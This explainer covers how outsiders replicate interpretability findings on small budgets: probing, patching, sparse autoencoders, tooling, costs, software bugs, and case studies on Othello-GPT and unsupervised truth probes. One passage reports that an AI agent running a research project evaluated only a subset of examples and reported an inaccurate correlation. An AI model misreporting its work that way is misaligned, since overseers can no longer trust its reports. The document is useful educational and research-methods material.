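# Independent low-compute replication of interpretability research

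## What counts as replicating an interpretability claim

Interpretability research is the study of what information a neural network holds while it processes an input, and which of its parts produce the output. Many of the best-known findings about language models come from large laboratories such as Anthropic, and some concern closed models, whose internals only the developer can examine. In independent low-compute replication, people outside the original team test such findings again on a small budget, using anything from one consumer graphics card to a few hours on a rented server. It depends on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and alter.

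It is often hard to tell whether a replication has succeeded. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third team later found that both were partly right, and that their results weren't comparable because they had used different experimental methods. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of what researchers measure inside a model and how they measure it.

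### The model and the tools

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Given the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, many modern models will predict C, because C followed B earlier. Researchers call this behaviour induction. They understand its workings unusually well, so it is a convenient running example.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At every token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads that list and adds something to it. The additions come from two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer does this:

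new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

The list at the top of the stack is the token's starting code plus everything the components added on the way up. The network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input.

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues worked out how a tiny transformer, with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, performs induction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how two heads work together when a text contains B followed by C, and then B again. A "previous-token head" in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, an "induction head" in the next layer puts most of its attention on that position and raises the model's score for the token there, which is C. The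 two heads form a circuit, a subset of a model's components said to carry out a particular task. The details are messier in larger models, but the principle is the same.

The lightest tool for checking that story is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Here the property could be which token came just before the current one. If the probe predicts this well from the residual stream at C, then information about B is present there, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it.

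To find out, one has to interfere. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Without the previous-token head, the preference for C should collapse. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on A B C A B and again on a corrupted text such as A E C A B, where the final B has no earlier match, and then copies one component's activations from one run into the other. The effect of a component is

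M(normal run) − M(run with that component's activations replaced)

where M is some measure of the output, often the gap in score between the right token and a wrong one. Small choices matter a good deal here. Lan and colleagues warn that measuring probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components come out as important, and that some corrupted texts push the activations into states the model would not normally reach.

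Individual neurons make awkward units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original activation vector, z lists how strongly each dictionary item is active, and D(z) is the reconstruction. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by a λ that the researcher picks, keeps most items inactive. Each dictionary item is a feature. Researchers usually label a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most, but the label is a hypothesis until someone tests it. An SAE for the induction example might have a feature that is active whenever a token has occurred before.

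Like an SAE, a transcoder uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of describing the output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers, and researchers can trace which features drove which others on a single prompt. These approximations can be rough. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which CLT reconstructions fully replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, and the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. The tracing method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so for A B C A B it takes as given that the second B attends to C.

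Steering means adding a vector to the activations, or clamping a feature at a chosen value, to change the model's output. For example, adding a direction associated with the token D at the second B may make the model produce D instead of C. All these methods need controls, which are comparison runs without the supposed cause, such as runs with a random vector or an untrained network. The organisers of the 2026 reproducibility challenge at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, point to work in which probes, SAEs and causal analysis gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

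### Four ways of repeating a result

The most modest check is a rerun, which uses the original code, model and data to see whether the same numbers come out. If they do, the report matches the computation, but the explanation may still be wrong because a rerun also reproduces any bug or badly chosen prompt. A mismatch suggests a problem with the code or the report, and isn't evidence for or against the claim about the model.

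In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to repeat interpretability projects and found many mundane problems, such as missing packages, missing files and arrays of the wrong shape. One project, also carried out by an AI agent, studied how a model predicts several tokens in a row. The repeat run produced a key correlation of 0.72, where the original report gave 0.66. The original agent had evaluated only a subset of the examples. The reported number and the account of how it was produced were wrong, but the finding largely held up, since the repeat run identified a circuit that overlapped with the original one.

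A reimplementation is better suited to exposing such omissions. The replicator rewrites the experiment from its description, usually for the same model. If the result recurs, it does not depend on a quirk of one codebase, and the description was good enough to work from. A failure is ambiguous because either codebase may have a bug, or the outcome may depend on an unrecorded choice, such as which corrupted texts to use. Comparing intermediate values against existing software helps to narrow down the cause. Before running the experiments in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Éric Jacopin compared his own CLT program with the reference software and found that both picked out the same top features in all 90 cases.

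Replicating a claim on another model is a stricter test than replicating it on the original, but small teams often have no alternative because the original model is closed. A success is valuable because it shows that the finding was not peculiar to one network. A failure could mean that the original finding was wrong or that the experiment was too small to detect the effect. It could equally mean that the claim is true only of some models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), for example, probes detected an internal signal compatible with planning ahead in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not clearly in the smaller ones. A team that could run only the small models would have published a correct null result (an experiment that does not find the effect it looked for) with no bearing on the large ones.

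A stress test applies a published method outside its original setting to find where the result stops holding. Jacopin uses the term for experiments that change both the models and the way of finding features, and describes the parts that did not carry over as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". The BlackboxNLP organisers welcome negative results on the same grounds. If the result holds in the new setting, the test extends the range of the claim, but only as far as that setting differs from the old one.

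The field has no agreed terms for different kinds of replication. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information-retrieval conference, uses "replicability" when a different team uses the same experimental set-up and "reproducibility" when a different team uses a different set-up. The call of the same name from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, lists reproducibility, replicability and generalizability as separate goals but doesn't define them. Saying that a result "reproduced" therefore conveys little unless the reader knows what the second team kept and what it changed.

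### One claim, several parts

"Models perform induction with an induction head" sounds like a single claim. It contains at least four:

- The effect exists: the model really does favour C after A B C A B, and favours it less when B has no earlier match.
- The effect sits at a named place, say one particular head in the second layer.
- It has the stated explanation: the head works by matching the trace that a previous-token head left behind, and not by some other route to the same answer.
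- It holds in other models.

One part of an interpretability claim can replicate when another does not. A second team might confirm an effect, ablate the head named as its source, and find that the prediction survives because other heads do the same job. The effect would stand, but the claim about its location would need weakening. This is a realistic worry because, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Jacopin split that finding into three claims, only one of which carried over to small open models.

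Each part also needs its own kind of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The bottom rung is associations (does A go along with B?), the middle is interventions (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

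In a model that refuses harmful requests, a probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there. The layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Patching shows that changing a component shifts the output on average over the prompts tested, but not that only this component could do so or that the model needs it. An SAE with a low reconstruction error is one workable dictionary among many that might score about as well. A steering vector that reliably produces refusals lets researchers control the behaviour, but leaves open whether the model itself uses that direction.

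Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs like "encodes". They attribute this more to the field's unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, but it is still a practical problem for replicators. Suppose a paper uses patching to identify "the circuit" for a task. One team repeats the patching, gets the same effect, and reports a success. Another looks for a second circuit that does the task equally well, finds one, and reports a failure. Both results are correct, because the teams tested different readings of the claim.

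### What could carry a finding to another model

The last part of the claim, that it holds elsewhere, needs its own justification, because finding a circuit in one model doesn't show that other models have it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a question about samples and populations. Researchers study particular models, each with its own architecture, starting parameters and training data, but want to draw conclusions about language models in general. Nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be, and the available models are a poor sample because they were built to serve particular research or commercial interests.

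Even the meaning of "the same circuit" is unclear. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 1 in layer 3 to have the same function in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Trott proposes five axes along which the parts of two models might correspond, and induction heads can illustrate all five.

| Axis | What the models have in common | Example of a claim |
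|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job | Both models have heads that copy whatever followed the earlier occurrence of a token |
| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training | The heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens of training text |
| Positional | It sits at a similar absolute or relative depth | The heads are about halfway up the stack of layers |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way | The heads depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
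| Configurational | It has a similar geometry | The heads' parameters fall in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott judges that induction heads match on four of the five axes, all except the configurational one. He regards shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Agreement on other axes adds confidence, and disagreement is also informative, especially if it corresponds to a known difference between the models.

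Trott tried out two of the axes on a 2022 Mac laptop. He studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released several versions that differ only in their random starting point. For each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, he measured nine such versions at 16 stages of training. Timing was very regular. The heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or some 2 billion tokens, and a curve based on the training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in attention strength. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, and their attention rose more steeply and peaked higher. Position was much less regular. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the starting point.

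The test is deliberately easy, with a simple behaviour and closely related models. Trott checked only where the heads attend, not whether they matter to the models' predictions, so the functional axis remains untested. Still, the result shows that a replicator who looks for a head only at the published layer of another model may find nothing and report a failure, when the same kind of head is one layer up.

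Trott argues that even if automatic circuit-finding tools let researchers analyse every new model afresh, they would still need an account of which models resemble each other, and in what respect, to make sense of the many circuits they found. Small teams have a more immediate need for such an account when the original model is closed, because the case for learning anything about it from an open model rests entirely on these resemblances.

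### Degrees of independence

A replication can be independent in its people, code, method, model and employer, but few are independent in all five. Each shared element can introduce the same mistake into both studies. Shared code brings the same bugs, and a shared method brings the same blind spots, such as a corrupted text that misleads both teams in the same way. People from the original team know the unwritten choices that made the experiment work, and they and their employer may have a stake in the result. The ECIR organisers accept no submissions from the original experiment's authors.

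Some well-known replications had help or a co-author from the original laboratory. For example, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses Qwen3 models to follow up Anthropic's work on planning, and Ameisen is also first author of the 2025 paper on the circuit-tracing method behind that work. The follow-up studies new models that are open to anyone, but it draws partly on the same expertise.

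When a replication fails despite advice from the original authors, it is hard to blame clumsy use of the method, but a success with their help shows less about whether outsiders could have got there unaided. Jacopin's study was much more independent. It had a different author, employer, program, set of models and way of finding features, although it relied on transcoders that others had trained. When so much changes at once, a failure to reproduce part of the claim has several possible explanations, and the experiment alone may not be able to separate them.

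## The weights, tools and computing power a small team needs

Jacopin's test of rhyme planning differed from Anthropic's in many ways, partly because Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. He had to use another model, which needed its own transcoder. To repeat an experiment, a team needs the model's weights, a trained dictionary or probe, the prompts, the code that alters the activations, the settings, and a rule for scoring the output. It can find substitutes for most of these, though some are much better than others.

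### From weights to score

Outsiders need a model's weights to test a claim about that model directly; without them, they can only test whether the claim holds in an open model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and released the weights, the game data and their code. Neel Nanda re-analysed the model with simpler probes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and writes that his project would have been impossible without that release.

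If the model is open but the dictionary is not available, a team can train its own dictionary. The interpretability company Goodfire did this for GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, to test whether CLTs would recover a circuit that researchers already understood. For bigger models, small teams usually use dictionaries that others have trained. Anthropic's transcoder had 30 million features, and the open ones Jacopin used were ten to two thousand times narrower. Under the same protocol, his strongest steering effect varied more than a millionfold between combinations of model and transcoder, and he attributes the differences to the transcoders. A team with only one transcoder could easily have mistaken a property of the dictionary for a property of the model. Probes are much easier to recreate, and Nanda's were plain logistic regressions.

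Prompts can be harder to replace than they look, because the model may fail at the task researchers want to study. Jacopin's small models never rhymed on bare prompts, but they rhymed up to 78% of the time after he primed them with several lines of verse. The exact tokens also matter. On Qwen3, a wrong assumption about the marker that opens a text made his program measure the probability of "self" instead of "myself", without producing an error message.

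The intervention code has to read activations from the same point in the network that the dictionary's developers used in training. An earlier program of Jacopin's read them after the MLP instead of before it. Three rhyme features appeared active at the final token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but all three were exactly zero when he read the activations from the correct point. He found the mistake by using the transcoder to reconstruct the MLP's output. The correct input gave a close match (a cosine similarity of 0.945 at one late layer), while the wrong input gave a worse reconstruction than predicting zero everywhere.

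When a paper omits its settings, replicators need extra computing time to search for them. Anthropic did not publish a steering strength for the rhyme experiment, so Jacopin tried eight values between 0.5 and 100 at every position in the prompt. The best value was 1 for one combination of model and transcoder and 25 for several others, so a replicator who guessed a single number could have missed the effect. Results can also depend on the software version. One of Jacopin's headline probabilities fell from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights when the underlying software changed.

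Two teams need a scoring rule to tell whether they agree. In one of Jacopin's runs, steering multiplied the probability of the target word by 33,860. The probability had started so low that it only reached 0.009, so the model would almost never have written the word. He recommends reporting the baseline, the absolute probability and some measure of what the model writes.

### What the shared tools do

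Most small teams write very little of this software themselves. TransformerLens, a free Python library, gives every supported model the same set of named points where a researcher can read or overwrite activations, so code for one model needs few changes to run on another. Until recently, its maintainers had to rewrite each new architecture inside the library, which was slow and could introduce bugs. The version released in April 2026 instead wraps the implementation published on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Support grew from roughly two dozen model families at the 2.0 release to 48 architectures and some 9,000 models. Support for splitting a model across several graphics cards or loading it at reduced precision was still planned, so the new version best suited models that fit on one card.

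Another library, nnsight, helps with models too large for a researcher's own hardware. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes an intervention in ordinary Python, which the library turns into a graph of operations and can send to a remote server. The server belongs to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American project. It keeps large models loaded, runs each request on them and sends back the results. Many people share one copy of a model, and a request may take only a fraction of a second. A researcher can therefore develop an experiment on a small model at home and run the same code on a huge one. The models listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest open-weight models. The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it is open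 only to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. Everyone else can use nnsight on their own hardware.

Ready-made dictionaries save even more. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features for ten Gemma 3 models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Alibaba has published dictionaries for Qwen, a Fudan University team for Llama 3.1 8B, and individual researchers for Gemma 4, OLMo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Neuronpedia, a free website, hosts these and many others, with over five terabytes of data. Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes, so a replicator can check whether a published label looks plausible before writing any code. Visitors can also steer some of the models from a browser.

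Researchers can trace circuits through such features with circuit-tracer, an open library that participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme built with the research group Decode Research. It draws a graph of the circuit for each prompt and lets the user test the graph by changing a feature. Since January 2026 it has worked with almost any open model for which someone has trained transcoders. circuit-tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists single-layer transcoders for models up to Gemma 3 27B, but cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and gpt-oss 20B. Jacopin writes that no tool could draw these graphs for his CLTs "at consumer scale". Three of his six CLTs are on that list, so the obstacle may have been the size of his graphics card more than a lack of software.

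AI coding agents now do some of the setup. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, say getting started takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They describe a tool that lets an agent repeat a named paper on an open model, even on a MacBook. Zach Goldfine built it while he was still learning the field. His first attempt, a draft, repeated an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

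### What replications have cost

The documented budgets are hard to compare because replicators recorded different things. Nanda counted his own hours, Jacopin listed his hardware and running times, and Joseph Bloom estimated the price of a training run in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. An independent researcher who repeated one of Anthropic's introspection experiments on Llama 3.1 405B reported the type of server. The experiment adds a concept to a model's activations and tests whether the model detects it.

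| Project | Model studied | Documented budget |
|---|---|---|
| Othello re-analysis (Nanda) | One small transformer | About 20 hours of work over a weekend; the write-up took much longer |
| SAE training (Bloom) | GPT-2 small | 20 hours and about $10 for one SAE on a workstation card; later 3 hours for a smaller one |
| Rhyme-planning test (Jacopin) | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | One 16 GB consumer card; 3 to 4 minutes to search a transcoder for rhyme features, then seconds per steering strength |
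| Introspection test | Llama 3.1 405B | A rented server with eight H100 cards |

The low figures exclude a lot of work by other people. Nanda didn't have to train Othello-GPT. For each combination, Jacopin downloaded 17 to 41 GiB of models and transcoders that he would have struggled to train on his own GPU.

For large models, the first limit is memory. The weights alone need

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

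Researchers commonly store each parameter in two bytes. Gemma 2 2B, which despite its name has 2.6 billion parameters, then takes 5.2 GB and fits easily on a 16 GB card. A model with 14 billion parameters takes 28 GB and doesn't fit. The sum for Llama 3.1 405B is

- at two bytes each: 405 billion × 2 = 810 GB
- at one byte each: 405 billion × 1 = 405 GB
- available on the server: 8 cards × 80 GB = 640 GB

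At two bytes per parameter, the weights exceed the server's memory by 170 GB, even before counting activations. At one byte they leave 235 GB free. The replicator therefore used an eight-bit format, which rounds every parameter much more coarsely. This rounding usually does little harm to a model's answers, but it could matter more in this experiment, which depends on adding a vector of just the right size to the residual stream. The result was null, and the replicator could not rule out reduced precision as the cause.

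Eight newer H200 cards, with 141 GB each, would have held the two-byte weights, but the replicator could not justify the cost of renting them. The replicator could have done a cheaper partial check by running Llama 3.1 70B, which needs about 140 GB at two bytes per weight, in both formats on the same server and comparing its responses to the added vectors. That would have shown whether the rounding disturbs this kind of experiment at all, though not whether it did so in the larger model. Because of cost, the replicator also tested only two concepts, far fewer than Anthropic did.

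### What a bigger budget would not buy

Renting hardware would not have let the replicator run the same test on Claude, where Anthropic reported the effect. Small teams also can't use a closed model's proprietary dictionaries or train their own, because training one requires the model's activations.

Unpublished settings also make replication harder. Jacopin could search for the best steering strength on Gemma, but he couldn't use the result to infer what Anthropic used on Haiku, because strengths don't transfer between models or even between transcoders. He also notes that the original figures are interactive charts without tables of numbers, so he had to work out several free parameters himself. A laboratory has commercial reasons to keep its weights private, but it is harder to see what it gains by leaving out a steering strength or a baseline probability. Publishing those would help replicators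 a great deal.

### One bug, many studies

Shared tools also spread mistakes. The release notes for TransformerLens 2.8.1 include a correction to the rotary base for the Llama 3.1 models, a constant that helps determine how a model represents the order of tokens. Anyone who had studied those models with an earlier version had been studying a slightly wrong copy. In January 2026 Decode Research fixed an error in circuit-tracer that affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. The graphs include "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to explain. Some transcoders have an extra direct path from input to output, which the program had left out of the calculation, so the unexplained part looked larger than it was. Two independent teams using the library would have got the same inflated figure.

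A bug can also leave a team with a usable product but a wrong explanation of the results. Bloom's training code included "ghost gradients", an extra term meant to revive dictionary items that never activate. Within a day of the release, a reader noticed a misplaced function that set negative numbers to zero, which stopped training from adjusting when the dead items activate. The SAEs were still fairly good. Bloom had credited ghost gradients with the small number of dead items, but in the later layers the number was small because he had made the dictionary smaller at the same time.

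Deliberate changes to a software library can also break a rerun. By default, older versions of TransformerLens rescaled and centred a model's weights on loading, which changes the model's internal values but not its predictions. Version 3 keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour, according to the library's migration guide. A probe or steering vector made under the old default may therefore fail under the new one, even though the model is the same and the code runs. Replicators need to record the library version along with the model's name.

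The usual safeguard is to give two programs the same input and compare the numbers. Larson's release added tests that compare each wrapped model with the Hugging Face original, and circuit-tracer has tests to check that its TransformerLens and nnsight versions produce identical results. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released its own engine for running models and reading their activations. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes comparing it with other engines on more than 50 models and finding several incorrect outputs from the others.

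Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence when both rely on the same code. TransformerLens 3 and nnsight both normally run Hugging Face's implementation, so a fault there could alter both programs' results in the same way. The old TransformerLens had more bugs of its own but was a more independent check. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a trade-off between using standard names for the parts of every model and matching the original model exactly. His library adds standard names on top of nnsight and tests each model as it loads. Those tests caught a bug in a new Hugging Face release on its first day. Neuronpedia's engine normally runs models through vLLM, a separate implementation, so a match with Hugging Face is stronger evidence.

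Replicators can also test their code on a case where they already know the correct result. Jacopin copied activations between two poems that were identical up to the position he was copying. The activations there had to be identical too, so copying them should not have changed the output. An earlier version of his program failed this test, and he traced the failure to a defect in the code.

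## Replications of probing results

Code can pass every check of this kind and still support a wrong conclusion about the model. Probes are especially prone to this because they are easy to train and their accuracy is easy to misread. Outsiders have examined two well-known probing results in detail. The first, about Othello-GPT, held up in a simpler form than first described. The second was a method for identifying what a language model represents as true. Critics reproduced much of its accuracy but showed that the explanation for it was wrong.

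### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs caught between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change squares far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game, without the board or the rules. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

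To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the team trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. Their lowest error on an untrained network was 26.7%, so training had made little difference. Probes with a hidden layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one.

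The team then tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position (legal moves missed plus illegal ones predicted), against 2.68 without the edit. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that this representation affects its predictions and "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

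That last conclusion conflicted with an assumption behind a lot of interpretability work, including most steering, that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, which a weighted sum can read. Nanda suspected that the probe was doing part of the computation itself, using a simpler representation in the model. His clue was a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so the neuron was tracking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

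Suppose a black disc stays on E6 for several moves. The disc counts as "mine" when black is about to move and as "theirs" when white is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| Player to move | Disc is | m | t | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black |
| White | Theirs | −1 | −1 | Black |
| Black | Theirs | −1 | +1 | White |
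| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | White |

A linear probe working from m and t computes am + bt + c and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. The results for the two black rows add up to 2c because the other terms cancel, so c must be positive if the probe is to get both right. The results for the two white rows have the same sum, which would require c to be negative, so no linear probe can classify all four rows correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can, and Nanda guessed that the original ones did. The example also explains the linear probes' middling score. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

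Nanda first trained a linear probe only on positions with the same colour to move, which removes the alternation. It was almost perfect, and it did reasonably well on the other colour's turns once he flipped its output. In a fuller study of the same network, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained new Othello networks from scratch and compared the two sets of labels. The best accuracy at any layer was:

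| Probe and labels | Original study | Re-analysis of the same network | Newly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | not tested |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The intervention also became simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors across 1,000 positions, about the same as the original method's 0.12. The average was 2.72 without any intervention.

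They write that their results do not contradict the original paper, and Martin Wattenberg is an author of both. That is fair to the two most important conclusions, that the network represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves, but generous to the claim about non-linearity. The original linear probes did fail, and both follow-ups saw the same failure, but the cause was the choice of "black" and "white" as labels, not the network's representation. According to Nanda, Wattenberg had expected a truly non-linear representation. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had predicted in a discussion with him that the probe was computing on top of a linear one.

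The new networks also showed that a probe can read information that the network barely uses. A linear probe could read most of the board from a network with a single layer, but changing that information had little effect on the network's moves. In the eight-layer version, interventions worked in the middle layers but failed in the last two, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board by then. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the original network often determines the legal moves before it has computed the full board, so it doesn't always rely on the full board.

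### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers can check a probe of an Othello model against the real board, but nobody has a comparable ground truth for what a language model represents as true, because human labels only record what humans think. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that doesn't use labels.

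CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a probe to give each text a probability p of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

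[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises hedging. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25. The loss is zero when a probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", but also when it gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No", which is the wrong answer. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so someone has to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one, so the accuracy can't fall below 50%.

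Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it answered directly, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that CCS works because truth has to be consistent in ways that few other features in a model are.

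In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on Meta's LLaMA 30B. They used short factual statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes achieved a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. At the fourth-last layer, the average probability was 0.99 for the plain statements and 0.01 for the negated ones, although only about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the training objective almost perfectly.

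Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but it didn't with these probes, which had a hidden layer. A shorter version of the study, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, adds that linear probes scored 53–56%. A linear probe can't use the average difference between the two groups once the averages are subtracted, so these must have found some other feature unrelated to truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann changed both the model and the kind of text, so their experiment was more a stress test than a repeat of the original. LLaMA processes text strictly from left to right, and GPT-J, the only model of that type in the original study, had also done poorly, with an accuracy of about 62%. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang repeated an earlier modification that improves CCS on such models. A reader of the short version also objected that Levinstein and Herrmann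 had probed only late layers, and that middle layers tend to work better. Their low accuracy therefore shows that CCS is fragile, but not that it fails everywhere.

Probes trained with labels also failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's published truth probe, and it correctly classified 81–83% of scientific facts on a topic outside its training data. On negated facts it scored 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the plain versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to 53–60%. *Truth is Universal* starts from this failure and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The earlier probes seem to have failed because of how they were trained, not because the activations lacked truth-related information.

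Levinstein and Herrmann raised a broader objection to CCS that better training would not remove. The probabilities of "this is true and commonly believed" and its negation add up to 1, just as they do for "this is true", so consistency alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a formal version of this kind of objection. For any property that sorts questions into two groups, let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe that outputs p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h makes the first term [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for any such property therefore gets a perfect score, however irrelevant the property is. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it, so the team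 also ran experiments. They used one model from the original study, and also Chinchilla, a closed model belonging to Google DeepMind, where most of the team worked.

With ordinary prompts, CCS classified film reviews as positive or negative about as well as Burns's team had reported. Farquhar's team then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though Farquhar's team concedes that the probes may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

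A subtler test used a prompt in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers on company texts while doing well on all other texts. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

Burns had anticipated part of this objection. In a 2022 essay, he accepted that a model might contain several truth-like features, but expected them to be few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing the beliefs of many different groups and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and that each of those sets of beliefs could pass the consistency test.

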